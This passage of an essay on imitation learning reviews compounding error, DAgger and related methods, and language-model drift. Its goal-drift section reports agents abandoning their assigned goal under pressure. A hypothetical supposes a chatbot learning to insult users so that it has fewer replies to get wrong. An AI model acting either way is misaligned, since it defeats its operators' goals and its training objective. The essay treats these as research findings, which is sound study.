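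An experiment with simulated walkers gives similar evidence. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that could see the full state of the simulation, then trained learners to copy them from only the three most recent observations. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. The loss from behavioural cloning grew strongly with the horizon. It grew less with DAgger, which trains the learner on the actions the expert would take in the states the learner reaches. Foster and colleagues had found that the horizon had almost no effect on behavioural cloning in similar tasks where learners saw as much as their experts. Song and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between learner and expert may be a more fundamental cause of compounding than a shortage of recordings.

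This is a problem for copying kindness from transcripts. A person may respond gently to a curt message because they know the sender's father is ill. If the transcript does not mention this, the training data show gentleness in one conversation and firmness in another, with nothing to explain the difference.

### Actions on a continuous scale

Foster and colleagues' argument limits the probability that the learner ever disagrees with the expert. This works when the choice is between cooperating and defecting, or between the tokens of a language model, but it fails for a cloned steering angle, which is nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie give a simple example in which the expert's action is a reasonably smooth function of a single number between 0 and 1. A learner with $n$ exact samples can get within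 about $1/n$ of the right action everywhere, yet the probability that it disagrees with the expert can still be 100%, in which case the bound does not rule out losing the entire reward.

Small copying errors can compound even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with a family of problems in which the system is stable with or without the expert in control, the expert's actions vary smoothly, and the learner can copy the recorded actions closely. If the learner's policy is also smooth and has either no randomness or the same amount in every state, its loss in use can still grow by a factor of 1.05 per step. At that rate, an error grows about 130-fold over 100 steps and 17,000-fold over 200, unless it first reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

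The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. In one, the expert cancels a sideways deviation by pushing against it. In the other, the deviation would flip to the opposite side at the next step, so the expert cancels it by pushing the same way. The recordings contain no sideways deviations, so the learner can't tell which system it is in. The wrong correction more than doubles the deviation at every step. A compromise between the two corrections does less damage, but the deviation still grows exponentially in one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be copying the expert.

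In a 30-step simulation of such a system, plain behavioural cloning built up large errors. Random and zero inputs made larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both eventually outperformed every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable without the expert's control, errors can double at each step for every possible learner.

Two friends can differ in the same way as the two systems. When they go quiet, it is kind to ask one what is wrong and to leave the other alone. Recordings made while everyone was talking do not show which friend is which.

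Designers have several ways to limit the compounding that these results show is possible. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out around its usual path. Committing to several actions at a time can also help, and *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves a similar benefit for policies that predict actions from past states. Another option is to round each action to one of a fixed set of values, as robot controllers built like language models do. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) show that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the probabilities of the rounded actions change smoothly from state to state. More recordings do not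 remove the rounding error itself.

### The same partners as before

Every guarantee so far compares the learner with the expert in the environment that produced the recordings. In a game, that environment includes the partners. Foster and colleagues' experiments also tested each learner in the game on which it had trained, with new random seeds. Their bound can rule out a large loss from shift caused by the learner, but it does not cover changes in the partners or the payoffs.

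Of the 16 rules based on standing, eight cooperate when both players are in good standing, and only one of those is contrite tit-for-tat. All eight fit the recordings of mutual cooperation perfectly, so logarithmic loss can't be used to choose between them. Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds for all eight with the original partners, because they cooperate in every round and lose nothing. With a new partner who always defects, four of them retaliate, as the demonstrator would, while the other four keep cooperating and earn nothing.

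*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It considers a learner that copies an expert mediator, which recommends actions to several agents, as a navigation app does for drivers. In the paper's example, the learner exactly matches the expert's recommendations in every state that arises while all the agents obey. When one agent disobeys, the group enters a state that the recordings do not contain. The learner's recommendations there can be so poor that the agent gains far more by disobeying than it would have under the expert, and the difference grows in proportion to the horizon. Tang and colleagues point out that even infinitely many recordings of obedient agents would not help.

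Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, reach a similar conclusion for experts in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A learner can match these experts exactly in every state the experts visit and still be easy to exploit, but the paper identifies two conditions under which accurate copying protects the learner.

Copying errors need not compound if, for example, the demonstrations cover every state. In the ten-round game, they would have to include 349,525 histories. If the designer is right that the demonstrator's rule depends only on standing, they need to cover only the four combinations of the two players' standing, and recordings in which both players occasionally slip would soon include them all. A learner trained on all four could identify contrite tit-for-tat and play it against any partner. It still could not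 learn what the demonstrator would do if betrayal earned 40 points instead of 4, because the payoffs never varied.

The other condition is that the expert plays a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other players do. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the dominant strategy, so this condition covers copying a defector but not copying a cooperator. In the repeated game, no strategy is dominant, because the best reply to a partner who always cooperates begins with defection, while the best reply to the unforgiving partner begins with cooperation.

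## Do language models drift away from copied behaviour over long interactions?

A language model's state is all the text so far, including what the model has written. If a chatbot trained on transcripts of a patient assistant gives one curt reply, that reply becomes part of its state, which is now unlike anything in the transcripts. Researchers use the term *exposure bias* for this mismatch between training, where the model reads the demonstrator's earlier words, and use, where it reads its own. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the formal treatment of exposure bias to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues.

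### A constant error rate per token

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the best-known argument that long outputs must go wrong. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If $e$ is the same for every token, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is almost never correct. The same expression gave the chance that a learner and its unforgiving partner were still cooperating after $n$ rounds. It is a stricter measure than the quadratic bound, because it counts only flawless outputs and ignores how serious a mistake is.

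*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The assumption that a model cannot repair its errors looks weakest. A model that works through a problem in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, as *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. Miranda suggests treating text as either on track or off track, and able to move in both directions. If text goes off track with probability $e$ at each token and returns with probability $r$, the chance of being on track settles at $r/(e+r)$ instead of falling to zero. With $e$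 at 1% and $r$ at 10%, that is about 91%. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test, particularly for systems in which a program checks each step and the model can go back and try again.

Arbuzov and colleagues dispute that the error rate is constant. They cite studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, and argue that errors on the rest become rarer as text accumulates. If 90 tokens in an answer of 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry almost none, the answer is correct about 40% of the time. But a mistake on one of those 90 can be serious, because the text that follows is fluent and consistent with it. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

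The formula also implies that small gains in accuracy at each step can let a model complete much longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that a model which gets each step right with probability $p$ has an even chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. They cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time had been doubling every seven months. In their own test of looking up and adding numbers, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps in one go with at least 80% accuracy, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

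In the post reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate $e$ but maintains that it cannot eliminate the problem. Longer tasks therefore do not refute his argument, but the growth in task length does rule out any fixed ceiling calculated from the error rates of older models.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun makes a separate argument about world-caused shift. He says developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people will ask, but the training prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and a prompt unlike them can produce nonsense.

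### Planting mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's error rate stays constant as a task goes on. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50%. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

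Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline did not come from carrying wrong totals forward. It could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

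Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. They became less accurate as Sinha and colleagues planted more errors in the history, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but size did not prevent self-conditioning. A possible explanation is that training to predict likely text makes a model continue the patterns in its history, so many wrong sums make another wrong sum likely.

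Asking models to recheck their earlier work did not fix the problem. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but that works only when the task does not depend on older turns. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that had been trained to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). These "thinking" models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer to those answers.

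Thinking does not protect models equally on every task. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports tests of 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, with failed attempts in the prompt. The models' new solutions resembled the failed ones, even when the prompt labelled those as incorrect. Performance fell most for small open-weight models, but it also fell for frontier models. One of the small models, GPT-OSS-20B, made its answers worse when it repeatedly tried to improve them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar result for ten frontier and open-weight models, which were more likely to repeat wrong answers when the prompt contained more of them. Perhaps the adding task is unusual because a model can ignore its old answers and recalculate the total, whereas a failed attempt at the same problem gives it an argument to follow.

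Errors within a single piece of reasoning are also linked. According to *FoE* (2026), a study of large reasoning models, a wrong intermediate result can affect many later steps, and correcting one of those steps usually does not prevent new errors while the original remains. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed runs on more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks.

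### Losing the role or the goal

*Persona drift* is a language model's gradual departure from the character a developer or user specified. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. One proposed cause, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the instruction setting the role comes at the start and has less influence as the conversation grows.

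Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far three models' internal activity moved from its usual pattern in the assistant role. In each of several domains, another model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed within their usual range when they discussed coding or writing, but moved well outside it when the user was working through emotional problems or raised philosophical questions about AI. The user's choice of subject is a shift from outside the model, so a model's own earlier words cannot be the only source of drift. The large drift in conversations with troubled users is worrying, because that is where copying a considerate person would be most valuable.

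Language models can drift from their original persona during long coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers such sessions with 23 models from ten organisations and reports large differences between the models. Scores for Anthropic's models alone ranged from −0.05 to 0.83, a spread of nearly 30% of the scale. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the conversation history did not reliably restore the original persona.

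*Goal drift* is the similar tendency of an agent with a task to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike and colleagues introduced a test of it in *Technical Report* (2025). An agent manages a simulated investment fund and is told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, while news and messages push it towards the other goal. All the agents they evaluated tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period under this pressure.

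Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave newer models the same test. They stuck to the profit goal for all 30 steps with only minor lapses, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in a harder version, where the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal for 32 steps.

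A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test by Menon and colleagues, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The thinking version of Sonnet usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

A model can therefore behave well throughout a long test that starts from a clean record and still go wrong when it takes over from a bad record. The history acts as a second set of demonstrations, which the designer did not choose. Most models in these experiments, including recent frontier models, showed some effect of this kind. The experiments all date from June 2026 or earlier, so they don't show how far the effect persists in models released since.

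### The memory curse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, looked for something similar in social dilemmas. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, using seven open models and four games:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a Public Goods Game, in which three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally;
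- a Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, both receive the lower claim, and the lower claimant also gains 2 points while the other loses 2;
- a Trust Game, in which betraying a cooperator earns twice as much as mutual cooperation.

In the prompt, Liu and colleagues instructed players to maximise their total in the long run and to reason in writing before each move. They also told players that there was a 99% chance of another round after each one. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

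Most models cooperated little when they were shown no history, since they could not reward or punish what they could not see. Showing them one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but showing them more rounds then reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80.

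This "memory curse" lowered cooperation by 3 to 85 percentage points across the 18 affected combinations as the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. Liu and colleagues class the other ten combinations as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more, although one of them dipped to 90% at ten rounds. A model that was immune in one game could still be affected in another. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it could see at least one past round, but in the Trust Game its cooperation fell from 92.7% to 7.3%.

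To find out whether the history's length or its content was responsible, Liu and colleagues rewrote the history in the Trust Game. The players still saw 80 rounds, but only the last few were real, and the rest showed both players cooperating. The table lists cooperation rates with two real rounds and with entirely real histories.

| Model | Last 2 rounds only | Last 80 rounds, all real | 78 invented cooperative rounds, then 2 real ones |
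|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

The prompts in the last two columns cover the same number of rounds, so their content must explain the difference. The invented history also produced more cooperation than hiding the older rounds, so a good record actively helps. Its effect faded as real rounds replaced invented ones, and with 40 of each, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated only 11.6% of the time. An invented history that included mutual defection helped much less in the Traveler's Dilemma, where GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time after such a history, compared with 41.8% after a purely cooperative one.

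Another experiment paired a player that could see two rounds with a copy that could see 80. In the Trust Game, the player with the longer view cooperated less in all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, its cooperation rate was 4.2%, compared with 32.3% for the player that could see two rounds.

The players' written reasoning changed too. In more than 378,000 samples, Liu and colleagues counted cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", and defensive words, such as "betray" and "risk". As the number of visible rounds rose from two to 80, cooperative words became 57% less frequent in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, and defensive words also became slightly rarer. The models seem to have changed more by no longer considering cooperation than by becoming suspicious.

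Models often cooperated more when they did not write out their reasoning. With 80 visible rounds in the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first and 100% when it gave only its move. That is the largest gap at this history length, and Liu and colleagues' headline comparisons use, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. Across all 28 combinations with 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in seven and lower in four. In one of those four, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time in the Public Goods Game with reasoning and never without it. The contrast with the adding task makes some sense, because past defections are evidence about a partner, whereas old wrong sums are irrelevant to the next one. Listing those defections may make a model more likely to retaliate.

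Liu and colleagues then tried to change how a model reasons. They collected reasoning from the Public Goods Game, used another model to select passages that contained reasoning about future rounds, and kept 1,751 of them. They used these passages to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for Mistral-7B by supervised fine-tuning.

With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose in all four games, three of which were absent from the training examples:

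| Game | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | 14.7 |
| Public Goods Game | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |

The Traveler's Dilemma result was less stable than it looks, because between 12% and 25% of runs still collapsed into defection at some shorter history lengths.

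The adapter may have taught the model to think about the future, or simply to choose whichever move looks cooperative. Liu and colleagues selected examples by their style of reasoning, not by the move that followed, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Near-universal cooperation between copies of the adapted model would leave few defections in the history, so these scores are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a partner who kept defecting.

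### Feuds and copying errors

The memory curse resembles compounding error in that a defection becomes part of the state and makes further defections more likely. Liu and colleagues describe a stray defection that provokes retaliation, after which both moves remain visible for many rounds. Two tit-for-tat players fall into a similar cycle of retaliation after a single slip. A longer visible history also allows a slip to affect more of the later rounds.

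Nobody trained these models to copy one cooperative expert, so there is no demonstrator to measure their error rate against. A fall in cooperation need not be a mistake, either. Contrite tit-for-tat also defects against a partner who has defected without provocation, and a player that can see more of the past may find more defections to punish. Still, two contrite players would not stay locked in mutual defection, and many of these pairs apparently did. The history also includes the partner's retaliation, so the model's own moves are only one source of the distribution shift. Liu and colleagues varied how much of a match the players could see, not how long it lasted, so their results do not test whether losses grow with the square of the horizon.

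The usual argument about compounding error does not cover how a learner behaves in states missing from its recordings. In those states, a pretrained language model follows patterns learned from its pretraining text, which includes many quarrels. The familiarity of a bitter history may therefore cause trouble, because the most likely continuation of a quarrel is often more quarrelling. This would also explain why invented records of cooperation worked so well.

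Hiding all but the last two rounds would have restored much of the cooperation in these games. But it is a poor remedy in general, because a contrite player has to know who defected first, and a considerate assistant has to remember what has upset someone.

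## Does it help if the expert corrects the learner's own mistakes?

A learner that has just wronged its partner is in a state that the recordings don't cover, but the demonstrator may still know what to do there. To find out, we can let the learner play and make mistakes, then ask the demonstrator what it would have done at each point. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation.

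### How DAgger works

1. Record the expert performing the task and train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the current policy act for some episodes, with the expert taking over at random steps if the designer wishes.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each state that these episodes reached.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

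The learner's mistakes appear in the data as part of the history, but the learner is trained to copy only the expert's answers.

In round $i$, the expert takes each step with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner takes it otherwise. Early policies make many mistakes, some of which lead to states that a better policy would never reach, so the expert's help keeps the data relevant. But $\beta_i$ has to fall towards zero, because the aim is to collect states that the learner reaches by itself. If $\beta_i$ starts at 1 and halves every round, then by the eleventh round the expert takes no steps in about 90% of 100-step episodes.

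The guarantee for DAgger comes from the theory of *online learning*, in which a learner has to commit to a policy before it sees the examples that will test it. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the rate at which a policy $\pi$ would disagree with the expert in the states from round $i$. When the learner acts alone, its current policy $\hat\pi_i$ produces those states, so $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is its error rate in the states it reaches itself. Behavioural cloning leaves this rate uncontrolled. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the lowest average error rate that any single policy could have achieved on the states from all $N$ rounds. The *regret* is the amount by which the learner's own average exceeds it:

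$$\text{regret}=\frac{\ell_1(\hat\pi_1)+\ell_2(\hat\pi_2)+\dots+\ell_N(\hat\pi_N)}{N}-\epsilon_N.$$

An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Step 4 picks the policy that best fits all the data so far, which is a no-regret method if the loss function is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Informally, the learner can keep doing badly only if it keeps reaching new kinds of states, and each new kind is added to the data as soon as the learner reaches it.

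Once the regret is close to zero, the learner's policies have an average error rate of about $\epsilon_N$ in their own states, so at least one of them does no worse than that. Ross and colleagues put this rate into their recoverability bound, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. After about $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, some policy satisfies

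$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the horizon. If $u$ doesn't grow with the horizon either, the loss grows only in proportion to it.

The theorem assumes unlimited episodes in each round. With only a few per round, the basic version of the guarantee needs a number of rounds of order $u^2T^2$. The theorem also assumes strongly convex loss functions, which neural networks don't have, so it can guide their use but doesn't guarantee the result. And $\epsilon_N$ can be larger than the error rate on the original recordings, because the learner has to fit the expert's behaviour in a wider range of states. The theorem also doesn't prove that DAgger will beat cloning on a given problem, and Foster and colleagues found cases in which asking the expert questions doesn't help.

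### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. Their program set the steering five times a second by applying a simple linear rule to the screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so a bad enough error made the kart fall off, and the game then put it back in the middle of the track. A human player supplied the correct steering.

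More laps by the human player did not help the cloned program, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the program collected about 1,000 examples, or one lap's worth, in each round. It almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after 15. A program trained with SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among policies from different rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

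In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's player also got stuck, but the expert's answers for those states taught it to get free. Its average distance per stage was 2,980, out of a full length of about 4,200 to 4,300. The average rose slightly to 3,030 when the expert took half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's moves freed Mario from places where he would otherwise have stayed, which made the data more varied.

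A third task, reading handwritten words, is closer to text generation. The program read one letter at a time and used its guess for the previous letter to help with the next. It read 82% of letters correctly when it ignored the previous letter, and 83.6% when it had trained with the correct previous letter as input. With DAgger, it trained with its own earlier guesses as input, and accuracy rose to 85.5%. The gain may have been modest because a wrong guess changes only a small part of what the program sees next.

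### Other ways to learn recovery

Before DAgger, Ross and Bagnell had proposed *forward training*, which learns a separate policy for each step. It trains a policy for step 1, runs it, and then trains a policy for step 2 on the expert's choices in the states that result, continuing this way to the end of the episode. Each policy therefore trains on the kinds of states it will encounter in use. This is manageable in a ten-round game but impractical for a long conversation, because it needs one policy per step and produces nothing usable until it has trained the last one.

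DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car driving along a cliff edge. The expert's steering along the edge may be hard to copy, but once the car has gone over, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. A learner that minimises disagreements might therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately. Similarly, a chatbot could learn to insult the user in its first reply, because that counts as one mistake and, if the user then leaves, there are no more replies to get wrong.

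Their alternative, *AggreVaTe* (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures how much each action affects the final score. The learner plays up to a random step and tries an action, and then the expert takes over and finishes the episode. The next policy learns to choose actions that led to better scores from that point on. In a 100-round match, a defection in round 1 loses the pair 4 points with a tit-for-tat partner and 394 with the unforgiving one. DAgger counts each of these as one mistake, while AggreVaTe would treat betraying the unforgiving partner as almost a hundred times as serious. But AggreVaTe needs a way to score outcomes, and designers often use demonstrations because they don't have one.

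An expert who is much more skilled than the learner can also teach it to make choices it can't handle. Ross and Bagnell imagine a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safer one. An expert who takes over at the fork gets home faster by the narrow road, so the learner is trained to prefer it, even if no policy available to the learner can drive there without falling. Similarly, a mediator who can calm any shouting match might teach a learner to bring angry people into the same room, even if the learner can't calm them.

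The designer can also disturb the expert's control of the robot. In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a program adds random noise to the expert's actions, so the expert has to keep correcting the results. The learner then trains on these corrections by ordinary cloning. To choose the noise, DART trains a policy on the recordings so far, measures how its actions differ from the expert's, and adds similar errors to the next batch of demonstrations.

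Laskey and colleagues designed DART to avoid several drawbacks of DAgger. People find it tedious to label a learner's mistakes, a half-trained robot can get into dangerous states, and repeated retraining takes a lot of computing. On a simulated humanoid, DART needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise it added reduced the expert's total reward during training by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the expert. Four people also used DART to teach a real robot to reach an object in a cluttered space by pushing other objects aside. The robot performed 62% better on average than with plain cloning.

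In the repeated game, noise could turn 1% of the demonstrator's moves into defections while the recording keeps the intended move. About 9% of ten-round matches would then contain a slip followed by at least one more round, so the learner would see how the demonstrator makes amends. This may be enough if the learner copies those moves well. If the learner retaliates instead, a slip in round 1 against a tit-for-tat partner leads it to defect five times in ten rounds. The added noise would make the demonstrator defect three or more times in only about one match in 9,000. DAgger would cover these histories because the demonstrator labels the situations that the learner's own play reaches.

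### Noise and chunks for continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, small copying errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. In *Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) found one simple change that prevents this in systems that are stable by themselves and another for systems that may be unstable. Neither change requires asking the expert repeatedly.

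For stable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state, chooses a short sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing again. A cloned policy can destabilise such a system by reacting too often to the results of its own errors, and chunking gives each disturbance time to fade. They prove that, with long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the episode. The chunks usually don't need to be long, but the policy has to carry out each one in full, because predicting several actions and using only the first does not give this protection.

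In an unstable system, a policy that acts without new observations can quickly lose control. Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions in half of the recordings and use the expert's intended actions as labels. They prove that, for a given error on the recordings, the learner's error in use then grows at most in proportion to the horizon. The other half has to stay free of noise because noise pushes the expert off its usual path, and a learner trained only on noisy recordings could miss details of that path.

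A later version of the work, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2026), compares the fixed noise with DAgger and DART. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, one round of sufficiently noisy recordings did about as well as the methods that need several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than the fixed noise, in DAgger's case because the half-trained policies behaved badly.

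These results assume that the expert's control is stable, meaning that it recovers from small disturbances. The noise result also assumes that the system and the policies change smoothly. Betraying a partner is not a small disturbance, and contrite tit-for-tat cannot choose its next five moves without seeing how the partner responds. The case for asking an expert about the learner's mistakes is therefore stronger in social settings than in robot control.

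### Corrections for language-model agents

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to language-model agents that fix software problems. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised in coding.

At each turn, the agent carried out either the student's action or the teacher's, chosen at random, and the teacher's share of turns fell as training went on. The students trained on the teacher's chosen action for every state, whoever had acted. Li and colleagues also tested an AggreVaTe-style version, in which the student acts up to a certain turn and the teacher finishes the task. This version hands over control as AggreVaTe does but doesn't use its cost-to-go estimates.

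They compared these methods with three common ones, which differ in where the states and the training signal come from:

- Supervised fine-tuning takes both from the teacher.
- In reinforcement learning, the student produces the whole attempt, and training makes its actions more or less likely according to a score at the end.
- In *on-policy distillation*, the student also produces the whole attempt, but the teacher then assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher finds it more probable than the student did, and less likely in the opposite case.

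The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Li and colleagues could run 466 of its 500 tasks.

| Training | Who acts during training | What the student learns from | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | A score for each attempt | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Teacher's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
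| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | Student, then teacher | Teacher's actions | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | Student or teacher at each turn | Teacher's actions | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation, the best of the three common methods, by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. The smaller student's lead is about 18 tasks, so chance may account for part of it, but DAgger also came first for both students on 100 held-out tasks from another set. Ordinary imitation still produced most of the improvement. For the 4B student, supervised fine-tuning added 11.7 points, and switching to DAgger added another 4.4. The low scores for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret because it was trained on only 293 tasks and the others on 2,338.

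Li and colleagues also looked directly for shift caused by the learner. They let the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and measured how much its next-token probabilities differed from the teacher's on the text the student had produced. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10, then widened to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed close to 0.10. Further training on recordings of the teacher therefore eventually made the student less like the teacher in the states where it would have to act.

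On-policy distillation trains only on states the student itself reaches. This is a weakness early in training, because a poor student soon gets lost and the teacher then has to judge the rest of a failing attempt. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4B student solved 20% of a 100-task sample with DAgger and 13% with distillation. Distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which a person can't supply and which aren't available from many commercial models. DAgger only requires the expert to say what they would have written, which a considerate person can do.

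### A few turns at a time

Getting the teacher's answers for DAgger costs money if the teacher is a large model, and takes time and patience if it is a person. Ye, Blanchet, Bayati and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, studied how much the teacher has to do. They trained a student by cloning, let it attempt each task, and had the teacher take over at a random turn. They then retrained the original model on the teacher's demonstrations and these takeovers together. They did this once, whereas DAgger repeats the process.

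They used three benchmarks. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions that require several searches. In OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, it completes tasks on a computer's command line, and in ALFWorld, it finds and uses objects in a household described in text. For each benchmark, the table shows the shortest takeover that clearly beat the first clone and at least matched the best clone, which had learned from many more full demonstrations.

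| Benchmark | Length of takeover | Gain over first clone, in points | Gain over best clone, in points | Saving in teacher cost compared with best clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
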